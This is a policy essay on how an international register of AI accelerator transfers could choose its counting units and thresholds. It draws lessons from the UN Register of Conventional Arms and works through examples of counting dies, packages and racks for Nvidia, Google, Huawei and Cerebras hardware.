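# Reporting units and thresholds for an international register of AI accelerator transfers

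## What a register of AI chip transfers would record

An international register of AI chip transfers would compile governments' annual reports of which AI accelerators entered and left their territory, and which countries they came from or went to. No such register exists. Governments have reported their trade in conventional weapons to the United Nations in this way since the early 1990s, and researchers have proposed registers of AI chips, mostly as part of larger plans for governing AI development. Few of those plans settle what governments should count and in what units.

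### The hardware

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many more of these operations at once than an ordinary processor. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, descended from chips for video games) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts one firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86 per cent.

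People usually quote a chip's speed first, in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation is one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and now the usual reference point in policy papers, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes that figure in its draft treaty. FLOP without the "/s" is the total amount of computation in a job, and differs from FLOP/s as litres differ from litres per minute.

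Speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each value. Using 8 bits instead of 16 makes the values less precise but lets an H100 do about twice as many operations, some 1,979 trillion a second. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days for a training run of 10²² FLOP. Together the chips do 16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations a second, so the run takes roughly 632,000 seconds. In 16-bit numbers the same chips would need about two weeks. If a return gave a chip's speed without the format, a reader could therefore misjudge that speed by a factor of two, or by more for newer chips that also calculate in 4-bit numbers.

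A chip's speed in practice depends on how quickly it can get data as well as how quickly it can compute. Accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, and both the size of that memory and the rate at which the chip can read it matter. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. It can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so a task has to do about 295 operations on each byte it fetches before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Two chips with equal FLOP/s can therefore perform quite differently. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss this "memory wall" but still prefer plain operation counts as a regulatory trigger, because the memory figures are complex and vary too much.

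The links between chips matter because large models need thousands of chips working on one task. Inside a server, an H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes a second. Connections between buildings are far slower. Scher and colleagues set one of their tests for a networked group at 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) a second between separate machines, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

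A register could count hardware at several levels. A die is the piece of silicon with the circuits on it. A package is the housed component, with one or more dies and usually the memory too. A server is a computer that holds several packages, a rack is a cabinet that holds several servers, and a cluster is any set of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has all of these levels in one product. Each of its accelerator packages contains two processor dies, each server tray carries four packages, and 18 trays fill the rack. The delivery of one NVL72 could therefore be recorded as 1 rack, 18 servers, 72 packages or 144 accelerator dies, not counting the ordinary processors and the memory. The terms also vary between sources, and Scher and colleagues call the whole rack a server.

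### What a transfer register is for

The model is the UN Register of Conventional Arms. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly founded it in 1991 through resolution 46/36 L to promote transparency in armaments, and member states report their international transfers in seven categories of weapon each year. The idea is that a government that can see what its neighbours are buying has less reason to assume the worst, and that diplomats can see an unusual build-up early enough to respond. Openness may also encourage restraint. The *GGE UNROCA opening session note* (2024), from the start of the latest expert review of the Register, adds the aims of preventing misperceptions and destabilising accumulations of weapons. These statements of purpose come from the institution that runs the Register and are not evidence that reporting has prevented a build-up.

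Such a register produces a modest and rather dull document. The United Nations (2025) published 157 pages of information received from governments, including tables, for the 2025 edition of its register. A chip register would look much the same, with lines showing how many accelerators one country sent another in a given year.

A register would record chip transfers without permitting or forbidding them. It is easy to confuse with a licence system because both deal with exports. Under a licence system, an exporter asks its own government for permission before the goods leave, and the government may refuse. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department eased its rules in January 2026 for reviewing applications to sell chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. A state could license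 every chip it exports without telling other governments, or report every shipment without refusing any.

A register of holdings answers a different question, which is how much a country has. The two are connected by simple bookkeeping:

holdings at year's end = holdings at the start + domestic production + imports − exports − chips scrapped

A transfer register records only imports and exports. Suppose a country imports 100,000 accelerators, exports 20,000, scraps none and makes 150,000 at home. Its returns would show a net gain of 80,000, although its stock had grown by 230,000. This gap is small for a country that buys all its chips abroad, but it could be most of the growth in a country with its own chip industry. The omission of domestic production is probably the largest limit on using a transfer register to measure a build-up. The register also excludes rented computing, since a chip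 in one country can serve customers in another.

Some governments want to go further and track each chip. The US Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where advanced chips are, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. It was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's defence bill in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), concluded that the most workable method combines signals from the chips with physical inspections to follow up leads. They expect it to generate leads on smugglers at a feasible but real cost, and they think its shortcomings have had too little attention. Tracking for law enforcement requires the identity and intended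 location of every chip. An annual return between states needs only totals, such as 12,000 packages of one model sent from one country to another. This makes it cheaper and less intrusive, but it cannot be used to find a single diverted crate.

### The registers proposed so far

None of the proposed international chip registers is in operation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote that they knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence, only public estimates. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The proposals differ mainly in who would have to report.

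Several proposals would have companies report the transfers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chip producers, sellers and resellers report transfers of new cutting-edge chips bound for AI supercomputers, and lists questions to answer before anyone sets up such a registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) names the same three kinds of reporter and suggests that the registry could start with reports from as few as six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Each chip could later get a unique digital identity. The registry would cover "state-of-the-art" chips, a term too imprecise for a customs form.

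Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global compute supply registry that would cover production as well as trade. Chipmakers, fabrication plants and suppliers would tell an international body about their production volumes, technical specifications and sales. They say the first step is to define a high-performance AI chip. They would leave the definition to a working group of technical agencies, trade bodies and chip-producing countries, and they suggest MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests, as a possible basis. A separate chain-of-custody system in the same plan would log serial numbers, owners and declared uses.

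Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which anyone who owns AI chips or operates a data centre would have to tell a central regulator which chips they have and where. Each sale would update the entry with the new owner and location. They estimate that this is achievable in under a year, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They define "AI chip" using the US export-control criteria, which rest on total performance, performance density or marketing for data-centre use. They also sketch a second registry, for data centres, with a suggested power threshold of one megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s.

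Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms includes a registry that would track each state-of-the-art chip from fabrication to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Ansari rates the registry "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and does not specify who would file the entries. Ansari rates the analysis of existing trade data, using customs codes such as 8542, as possible today. However, that code covers all integrated circuits, so on its own it cannot distinguish accelerators from other chips.

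Two proposals come from online forums. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit to record the creation, sale, rental and destruction of AI chips. Manufacturers would enter new chips, and buyer and seller would ideally both confirm a sale. The register would cover any chip that could feasibly form a significant part of the training of a high-risk model, with a more precise definition left to further work. Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a purely American scheme under the Commerce Department. Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the department could begin with two or three companies. The group described chip registration as "widely discussed, but little researched", which still seems right on the question of units.

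One clear exception is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which states do the reporting. Each state would submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnects of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval, so the scheme is both a licence system and a register of holdings. The treaty's unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing capacity as a multiple of one H100, and a cluster counts once it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in computing capacity or memory. The definition of an AI chip still carries a bracketed note that an annex would have to make it more precise. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others, so they measure the capacity of the whole cluster.

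The others may have been able to leave the unit open because most of them give each chip its own identity and entry, so they can decide later how to add different chips together. States that exchange only yearly totals have to agree on a unit from the start. If two governments count in different units, their figures for the same shipment will differ even if both report honestly.

### Four decisions

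The designer of a transfer register has to choose which physical unit counts as one item. A single GB200 NVL72, for example, is one item if the register counts racks and 144 if it counts GPU dies.

The register also needs a qualifying threshold, the minimum performance a single chip must reach to be included. Many gaming cards and some laptop processors can run AI models, so a low threshold would fill the returns with consumer goods. A high one would leave out chips that are individually modest but useful in bulk. The register could use total processing performance, a measure from US export controls that combines a chip's speed with its number format.

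The unit for totalling transfers is a separate choice, because qualifying chips differ in speed. If one country imports 10,000 H100s and another imports 10,000 chips a fifth as fast, their imports are equal by chip count, but the first country's are five times larger by computing capacity. A register could use the count, the capacity or both, but every state has to report the same way.

The last choice is the size threshold, the quantity below which a transfer needs no report. A threshold spares officials the paperwork for a university's single server, but anyone who wants to avoid reporting can keep shipments below it. It has to be set together with the other choices. For example, if the threshold were 1,000 items, a shipment of ten GB200 NVL72 racks would go unreported if the register counted packages, of which there are 720, but both governments would have to report it if the register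 counted the 1,440 dies.

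## How the UN arms register sets its thresholds, and what carries over to chips

Governments have already made the same four decisions for weapons in the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The reported item is usually a whole weapon, and most types must meet a physical threshold to qualify. States count the qualifying weapons individually, and no transfer is too small to report. The thresholds have changed only a few times in more than thirty years, and the arguments over each change show the strengths and weaknesses of numerical thresholds.

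### The seven categories and their limits

The exact definitions are in an annex to the report of the 2016 expert review (United Nations, 2016). According to *Scope of items & national control lists* (Holtom, 2025), experts reworded the helicopter category in 2022 to add armed rotary-wing drones. The table gives the limits in force when the latest review began in December 2024.

| Category | What qualifies | Numerical limit |
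|---|---|---|
| I. Battle tanks | Self-propelled armoured vehicles with a high-velocity, direct-fire main gun | Unladen weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 mm |
| II. Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured cross-country vehicles that carry troops or a weapon | Room for at least four infantry, or a weapon of at least 12.5 mm, or a missile launcher |
| III. Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers, firing mainly indirectly | Calibre of at least 75 mm |
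| IV. Combat aircraft and armed drones | Fixed-wing aircraft, with or without a pilot, built or adapted to attack targets | None |
| V. Attack helicopters and armed rotary-wing drones | Rotary-wing aircraft with weapons and a built-in aiming system for them | None |
| VI. Warships | Armed military vessels and submarines | At least 500 tonnes, or any weight with missiles or torpedoes that reach at least 25 km |
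| VII(a). Missiles and launchers | Rockets, ballistic and cruise missiles and their launchers, but no ground-to-air missiles | Range of at least 25 km |
| VII(b). Portable air-defence systems | Anti-aircraft missiles that a person can carry | None |
| Plus one: small arms and light weapons | Portable weapons that fire a projectile by explosion, except antiques | Mortars must be under 75 mm; nothing made after 1899 is an antique |

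Calibre is the inside diameter of a barrel. A ship's tonnage here is its standard displacement, roughly the weight of the ship with its payload. Small arms are called the "plus one" because states report them alongside the seven categories, on a separate form.

Artillery is the simplest example of the usual pattern. A gun qualifies if its calibre is at least 75 mm, but its exact calibre does not affect the count. A country that imports eight qualifying howitzers reports 8, whether they are new or forty years old.

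A weapon below one category's limit drops out of the register only if no other category covers it. When experts discussed removing the weight limit for tanks in 2016, they noted that the next category already covered tanks lighter than 16.5 tonnes, so a 14-tonne tank is still reportable. A 70 mm mortar similarly falls under small arms. But no other category covers a 400-tonne patrol ship without long-range weapons, so it is not reportable at all. A badly placed limit therefore does much more harm in the warship category than in the tank category, which is a reason to give a chip register a second, simpler category for accelerators just under its main limit.

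The Register sets no numerical threshold for aircraft. It covers those that were designed, equipped or modified to attack targets, and excludes basic training aircraft unless they meet that test. The Register therefore already mixes measurement with judgements about purpose, and a chip register could do the same, for instance by including a test of whether a chip's maker designed it for data centres.

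Counting by the piece also requires rules for what counts as an item. The UN register counts missiles and their launchers on the same line, so ten launchers and a hundred missiles make 110 items. For portable air-defence systems, it counts the reusable launching mechanism, whether supplied alone or as part of a complete system, but states need not report missiles supplied without one. A chip register would need similar rules for dies, packages and servers.

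### What happens when a limit moves

In 2003 the experts lowered the artillery limit from 100 mm to 75 mm, although artillery itself had not changed much. According to the foreword to their report, United Nations (2003), they did this to make the Register more relevant to several parts of the world, particularly Africa. The old limit had excluded the 82 mm mortar, a standard infantry weapon in many armies. A country that imports 12 howitzers of 122 mm and 60 mortars of 82 mm would report 12 items under the old limit and 72 under the new one, a sixfold increase in recorded imports with no increase in actual imports.

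Some governments wanted to go further, and the 2016 experts considered limits of 50 mm and 35 mm. They noted that any change would affect the boundary with small arms, and that a much lower limit would alter the category's focus on weapons that fire indirectly, over obstacles and at targets the crew cannot see. They left the matter to the next group of experts.

In 2003 the experts also added portable air-defence missiles, but as a named exception, which the foreword says was meant to help keep them away from terrorists. These missiles failed the ordinary test because the missile category excludes ground-to-air missiles and because they fly much less than the 25-kilometre minimum. Naming them left that general limit unchanged, whereas lowering it to a few kilometres would also have brought in large numbers of battlefield rockets. A chip register may likewise need to list a chip model by name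 if it matters more than its rated speed suggests.

The register's minimum weight for warships no longer fits its purpose. Experts cut it from 750 tonnes to 500 in 2006, and the 2016 group considered a proposal for 150. Since then, navies and armed groups have begun to attack ships with small uncrewed boats. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reviewed 60 programmes to develop uncrewed vessels in 17 countries. Almost half of the vessels carry or could carry weapons. No vessel with a known weight exceeded 500 tonnes, and most weighed 10 tonnes or less. The study also verified 43 attacks between 2019 and 2024, at least 22 of them in 2024.

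The second half of the warship definition, on missile and torpedo range, is meant to cover small vessels with powerful weapons. It covers few of the armed uncrewed vessels, because most carry missiles that reach less than 11 kilometres. García García and colleagues found one clear exception, a Turkish boat that has fired a missile with a range of 40 to 50 kilometres. Even if a state reported such a transfer, a reader of the Register would learn that the vessel was uncrewed only if the state chose to describe the model, and many do not.

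A limit of 150 tonnes would still be fifteen times the weight of a 10-tonne attack boat. To include most of these boats by weight alone, the experts would have to lower the limit to about a tonne, which would also cover crewed coastal patrol boats that nobody regards as a threat to international peace. Tonnage separated dangerous ships from harmless ones reasonably well while dangerous ships were big, but no tonnage limit does that for uncrewed boats. García García and colleagues list four options: ask states to mark uncrewed vessels that already qualify, lower the limits, create a sub-category with its own criteria, or create a new category. They thought lower limits were unlikely to win consensus because they would require more reporting, and that a new category was unlikely because experts had put drones into existing ones.

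These ideas went to the 2024–2025 expert group. Holtom told a meeting of Arms Trade Treaty states in February 2025 that the group was also considering lowering the tonnage threshold for warships generally, changing the range threshold for missiles, ending the exclusion of ground-to-air missiles, and adding a full eighth category for small arms. The chair's remarks in the *GGE UNROCA opening session note* confirm that the group worked by consensus, so a single expert could block any of these changes.

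In resolution 80/28 of 1 December 2025, the General Assembly accepted the resulting recommendations to change the Register's scope. UNODA (2026) quotes the decision in its request for the following year's returns. The resolution keeps the "seven-plus-one" formula, so small arms did not become an eighth category. The request mentions no new tonnage or missile range, and UNODA's list of categories still has the heading "Warships" with no mention of uncrewed versions, which both aircraft headings include. This suggests that the proposals to change the numerical thresholds had little success.

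The Register's limits change slowly partly because other institutions borrow them. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may not define the seven categories more narrowly than the Register did when the treaty took effect in December 2014, so the Register's later wording on drones is not part of the minimum they must cover. Linney (2026), in *ATT Scope*, a statement for the campaign group Control Arms, complains that technology is overtaking the treaty's list and that some uncrewed systems may escape it, depending on how each state reads the text. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate is sceptical of widening the Register because others have used it for unrelated purposes, such as defining arms embargoes. The 2016 experts had noted only two cases in which the Security Council used the definitions in embargoes, so the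 practice was rare, at least until then. The suspicion would probably be stronger with chips. If a register took its qualifying threshold from American export controls, countries subject to those controls could easily see it as an extension of them.

### Weighted values and money

A count by the piece treats a new fighter and a worn-out one as equal. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, avoids this in its own arms-transfer data with a trend-indicator value, or TIV. It starts from a core set of weapons whose production costs it knows. It then places other weapons on the same scale by comparing features such as weight, speed, range, payload, electronics and year of production. A used weapon gets 40 per cent of the value of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier has substantially refurbished it. For each type of weapon in a delivery,

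TIV = number delivered × value of one new weapon × condition factor

and the total for a country is the sum over everything it received. Suppose a new fighter has a value of 50. Ten new ones come to 500, ten refurbished ones to 330 and ten used ones to 200, though in the UN Register each delivery is simply 10 items. The TIV is not a price. A gift of ten fighters has the same TIV as a sale, because the measure is meant to follow military capability from one country to another.

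The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also weights each item by what it can do, using the H100-equivalent as its unit. Weighting is in some ways easier for chips, because makers publish peak speeds and analysts don't have to compare a radar with an engine. SIPRI's use of production cost as an anchor would have to go, however, because each generation of chips does far more arithmetic per dollar than the last. So would its discount for used goods, since a three-year-old H100 that still works performs as many operations a second as it did when new.

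It would also be safer for governments to report the number of chips of each model and for the register's secretariat to convert those numbers into a weighted total. SIPRI is one institute applying one method to every country. If fifty governments each did their own weighting, differences in method would be hard to tell from differences in trade.

The Arms Trade Treaty's reporting template instead lets a government state the number of items, their financial value, or both, and report either the transfers it authorised or those that took place. This flexibility makes it easier for governments with different records to take part, but it makes their reports harder to compare. If an exporter reports 10,000 accelerators and the importer reports $400 million for the same shipment, a reader who assumes $30,000 per accelerator will infer that 13,333 arrived, a third too many. The importer may have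 bought complete servers and reported their full price.

Authorisations cause a similar problem, since a company licensed to export 20,000 chips may ship only 8,000. The 2016 United Nations report mentions that some states also send licence data to the UN Register, and welcomes this when they have nothing better. For chips, reporting the number shipped should be compulsory and reporting the value optional. The value can help expose a mistyped quantity, but chip prices vary too much with demand and with what is sold alongside the chips for value to serve as the main unit.

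### How well the model fits chips

The weapon thresholds work partly because outsiders can check many of them. A good photograph is often enough to estimate a ship's size, and anyone with access to a gun can measure its barrel, but a chip's speed can't be seen. Nvidia's H800, made for the Chinese market, used the same silicon as the H100 but had slower links between chips, and a customs officer could not have told the two apart by measuring them.

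The UN Register relies on governments to declare what they transferred, so it can use thresholds such as missile range that nobody can check by looking at the weapon. Chips are easier to test than missiles, because an inspector can run a standard speed test without destroying the chip. A numerical threshold can therefore work for chips, as long as officials apply it to a public list of models and rated speeds. But the description of the item, which is voluntary in the UN Register, would have to be mandatory for chips. An entry for battle tanks is still informative without the model, whereas the computing capacity of "5,000 AI accelerators" could differ by a factor of ten or more depending on the model. Chips that companies design for their own data centres will remain a problem, because a company that does not sell a chip has less reason to publish its full specifications.

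Keeping a threshold current is harder for chips than for artillery. A 75 mm shell does roughly the damage it did in 1992, and experts have changed the artillery threshold once since then. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip went from 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2017 (the V100) to 312 trillion in 2020 (the A100) and 989 trillion in 2022 (the H100), nearly an eightfold rise in five years. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reached about 330 trillion in its fastest 16-bit mode. A threshold of 300 trillion would have singled out the best data-centre hardware in 2020, but two years later it would also have covered this gaming card.

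As ordinary hardware improves, more of it passes a fixed limit, and the returns fill up with goods that no government is worried about. The uncrewed boats had the opposite problem, because the dangerous ones got smaller and fell below the limit. Chips could have both problems at once if developers learn to do more with large numbers of modest processors. An old limit still marks a real capability, since an A100 can do as much today as it could in 2020, and better algorithms may let its owner do more with it. That is a good argument against dropping older chips from the register just because newer ones are faster. A chip register can keep a numerical limit, but governments can't expect one number to last for decades.

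The arms model also assumes that a single item is worth knowing about. One frigate can alter the balance between two small navies, which is why the Register needs no minimum transfer size. One accelerator alters very little. At half its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a scale that the largest models had reached by 2025, would take it

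10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.01 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years.

Ten thousand H100s working together at the same efficiency would need about 117 days. A government would want to know how many chips went to one place and whether they are connected, but an ordinary line in an arms return doesn't include either fact.

Small arms are the best counter-example. One rifle does not destabilise a region, but states report rifles to the Register because large accumulations can. During the 2016 review, some experts argued that the Register's purpose is to identify dangerous accumulations, whatever the characteristics of the individual weapon. Almost the same reasoning applies to chips, so a chip register has more in common with the small arms category, the "plus one", than with the categories for tanks and warships. It can still use a count of individual items as its basic record, but it probably needs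 a minimum size, and it needs a measure of total computing capacity alongside the count.

The UN register's definitions also rest on the assumption that the goods are mainly military. The warship definition requires armament, and in 2016 some experts wanted to keep small arms separate because, in their view, the existing seven categories consist of weapons indispensable to offensive operations. The aircraft categories handle mixed uses by equipment, excluding a transport helicopter but including one with missiles and an aiming system. Most AI chips belong to companies and do commercial work, and no comparable feature distinguishes a military H100 from a civilian one. The same chip can run a translation service in the morning and analyse satellite images for an army in the afternoon. A chip register would therefore have to use a test of capability instead of military purpose, and it would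 cover a great deal of purely civilian trade.

Commercial ownership also complicates the word "transfer". Under the Register's explanatory notes, an arms transfer involves a change of title and control as well as physical movement across a border. That suits a government buying tanks, but a company can move chips abroad and still own them. Suppose an American cloud company ships 5,000 of its accelerators to its own data centre in Malaysia. If the exporting government counts physical departures and the importing government counts changes of title, the first reports 5,000 and the second reports none. The UN form lets each state tick the criterion it used (departure, arrival, title or control). For chips, it would be better to have every state count physical movement and record ownership separately, because requiring a change of owner would miss shipments by the largest buyers to their own overseas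 data centres.

Some exporting governments already treat advanced chips as strategic goods and collect export-licence data on them, much as they do for weapons. This supports using the arms model, since these governments would have a head start on reporting. But licences cover only the chips and destinations that a government has chosen to control. If a country lets its allies buy freely, it may have good records for only a few thousand of the more than one hundred thousand chips it exports.

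For a large exporter with decent records, the arms register's format would cope well with the volume of AI chip transfers. States trade major weapons in quantities small enough for an official to check line by line, while AI chips already exist in the millions. But an annual return has one line for each type of item and partner country, regardless of quantity. An exporter with 12 qualifying models and 60 customer countries would therefore need at most 720 lines, whether each line listed 40 chips or 40,000. The small-arms form has handled mass-produced goods this way for years.

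UNODA received returns from 71 of the 193 UN members in 2024 and 75 in 2025. The Register's chair said in December 2024 that participation had fallen to its lowest level ever. Many countries buy no tanks or warships in a given year and can report this in a one-page nil return. Experts who opposed a small-arms category in 2016 argued that it would remove this easy option, since nearly every country imports some small arms. Nearly every country also imports some powerful processors. Unless a chip register exempts small purchases, governments with few imports to report would lose the nil return and face the heaviest reporting burden.

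The Register works despite partial participation because the biggest arms exporters report fairly consistently. UNODA estimates that it captures about 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade. Chip production is even more concentrated, which should make exporter reporting more effective, but TSMC makes most of the leading accelerators in Taiwan, which is not a UN member. A register open only to UN member states would receive no report from Taiwan and would have to rely on importers to report the chips they received from there.

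## Deciding what counts as one device

The simplest way to measure a chip transfer is to count devices, much as governments count howitzers for the arms register. Unlike a howitzer, which crosses the border as one object, an accelerator may cross as a bare die, a finished package, a board, a server or part of a rack. The package is the best unit because it is the smallest piece of hardware that works as an accelerator, and makers usually publish a chip's speed per package. A register that counts packages still needs rules for loose dies, accelerators inside other equipment and packages that cross several borders.

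### From die to rack

A chip factory has to know how many working dies it ships, so a register that counted dies would start from good records. But after packaging, nobody can see the dies without taking the product apart, and governments would have to agree on which ones to include. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* describes a planned Google accelerator, the TPU 8t, with two compute dies, one die for input and output, and eight stacks of memory, each 12 layers high. An official could count 2 dies, 3 with the input/output die, or 99 with every layer of memory as well. The research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start stacking compute dies on top of one another in 2028, which would make the question harder. Dies also differ in size. Each compute die measures about 665 square millimetres in Huawei's Ascend 910C and about 400 in the newer Ascend 950.

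A board is a circuit board with one or more packages attached. Server builders often buy accelerators as boards, so a count of boards would match their invoices. But boards hold different numbers of accelerator packages: usually one on a graphics card, and two, four or eight on Nvidia's data-centre boards.

Servers and racks are the easiest units to count on a loading dock, but their contents vary widely. A full Nvidia rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and is hard to overlook. Nvidia describes one rack with 72 GPUs, another that will hold 144, and a configurable design with room for up to 256. It also offers a 40-rack set, the Vera Rubin POD, with 1,152 Rubin GPUs. At 72 to a rack, those GPUs fill 16 racks, and the other 24 contain different processors, storage or networking equipment.

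Counting packages has drawbacks too. Inside a server, cooling plates cover them, so an official has to rely on the model number and the maker's documents. Packages are also getting bigger. According to the roadmap that Epoch AI cites, TSMC's packages will have room for about two and a half times as much silicon in 2028 as in 2026. A country could therefore keep importing 10,000 packages a year while the computing capacity it received rose steeply.

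### Counting one rack

Nvidia's current rack-scale system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which went into full production in 2026. Like the older GB200 NVL72, it has 18 servers (Nvidia calls them compute trays), 72 accelerator packages and 144 accelerator dies. Each tray holds two boards, which Nvidia calls superchips. According to Nvidia's specifications, each board has two Rubin GPU packages and one ordinary processor.

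| Unit | In one rack | In 100 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 1 | 100 |
| Server (compute tray) | 18 | 1,800 |
| Board (superchip) | 36 | 3,600 |
| Accelerator package | 72 | 7,200 |
| Accelerator compute die | 144 | 14,400 |
| All Nvidia chips and memory chips | 1,296 | 129,600 |

The last row uses Nvidia's own total. It includes 12 chips for each GPU package, which would be consistent with two compute dies, eight memory stacks and two input/output dies. The rest of the total is ordinary processors and networking chips. An exporter could truthfully report the same 100 racks as anywhere from 100 to 129,600 items.

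An advantage of counting packages is that the total does not depend on how the GPUs are housed. If the same 7,200 GPUs arrived in servers of eight instead of four, the number of servers would fall from 1,800 to 900, and if they arrived loose, it would fall to zero. The number of packages would be 7,200 in all three cases.

### Misleading names and unusual chips

Officials can't rely on the product name for the device count. The "72" in NVL72 is the number of GPU packages, but in March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company would count dies from the Rubin generation onwards, a change reported in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU*. The coming rack became the NVL144, although it still had 72 packages. Notes on the Rubin chip by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, record that Nvidia was using "NVL72" again by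 the CES trade show in January 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* confirms that the company had gone back to counting packages.

Nvidia has since reused the abandoned name NVL144 for a later rack that will have 144 GPU packages, so "ten NVL144 racks" means 720 packages in a document from 2025 and 1,440 in one from 2026. In 2025, "NVL576" meant a single rack with 144 packages of four dies each, but in 2026 it means a group of eight racks with 576 packages in total. The register's public list of models would therefore also need to identify each product by the maker's part number and give its number of packages.

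Google's product names are also inconsistent. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the number in "v5p-32" refers to processing cores, and each chip has two, so a v5p-32 is a group of 16 TPU chips. For the related v5e, Google Cloud uses the number of chips. Software can also overcount chips. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes a chip made of two dies that software lists as two separate devices. A data centre that relied on this count for its inventory would record a full group of 9,216 chips as 18,432 devices.

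Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two compute dies, and press reports give its output sometimes in dies and sometimes in chips. A Bloomberg story from September 2025, which ran as Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, put the company's plan for 2026 at about 600,000 910Cs, and at as many as 1.6 million dies overall. The plan also included 100,000 units of a chip with four dies, which accounts for the difference:

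600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1,600,000 dies, in 700,000 packages

Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei would produce 1.5 million units in 2026, with a different mix of models. Counted in packages, this estimate is more than double the earlier plan, but a reader who compared 1.5 million directly with the plan's figure of 1.6 million would think that Huawei was roughly on plan.

Dies sometimes cross borders before they are packaged. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a report by the think tank CSIS. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, enough for 1 million 910Cs. A register that counted only packages would not have recorded the shipment. A register should therefore list loose compute dies, including those on uncut wafers, on a separate line and exclude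 them from the package total. When the importing country packages them, they become part of its domestic production.

Cerebras, an American company, makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other makers cut into separate dies. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* describes the design as a grid of 84 identical dies that stay joined. The latest version covers 46,225 square millimetres and does 56 times as much computing as Nvidia's B300, according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*. Each rack holds three wafers, so an official could record ten racks as 30 items by counting wafers or 2,520 by counting dies. Counting each wafer as one package makes more sense, because it ships and works as a single processor. But by Cerebras' figures, those 30 wafers would do as much computing as 1,680 B300s, so a count alone would badly understate the transfer.

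### Accelerators that cross several borders

Many accelerators cross two or more borders before anyone uses them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) is a ruling on one such product, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72. An assembler in Mexico imports finished four-GPU compute trays from Taiwan and fits 18 trays into a rack. It adds cooling, power and networking, tests the rack and ships it to the United States.

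For 100 racks, Taiwan would report exports of 7,200 packages to Mexico, and Mexico would report exports of 7,200 to the United States. Total exports would be 14,400, although only 7,200 packages exist. If another country had first mounted loose packages on the trays, the total would be 21,600. The net figures would still be right, since Mexico's imports and exports cancel out and the United States gains 7,200. The repeated counting distorts the world total and any ranking of countries by exports.

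The route through Mexico is common. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that a significant part of the growth in Mexico's imports of AI hardware came from Taiwan, and that its exports went overwhelmingly to the United States.

To prevent the double count, a package enters the world total only once, when it first leaves the country that packaged it. Any later export is a re-export, which the exporter reports on a separate line with the name of the packaging country. Fitting a package to a board, server or rack does not create a new accelerator. In the example, Taiwan reports 7,200 first exports (assuming it also packaged the GPUs), Mexico reports 7,200 re-exports, and the world total is 7,200. The American customs officials used similar reasoning to decide that the finished rack still came from Taiwan, because the trays do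 the essential processing and the work in Mexico does not turn them into a new product.

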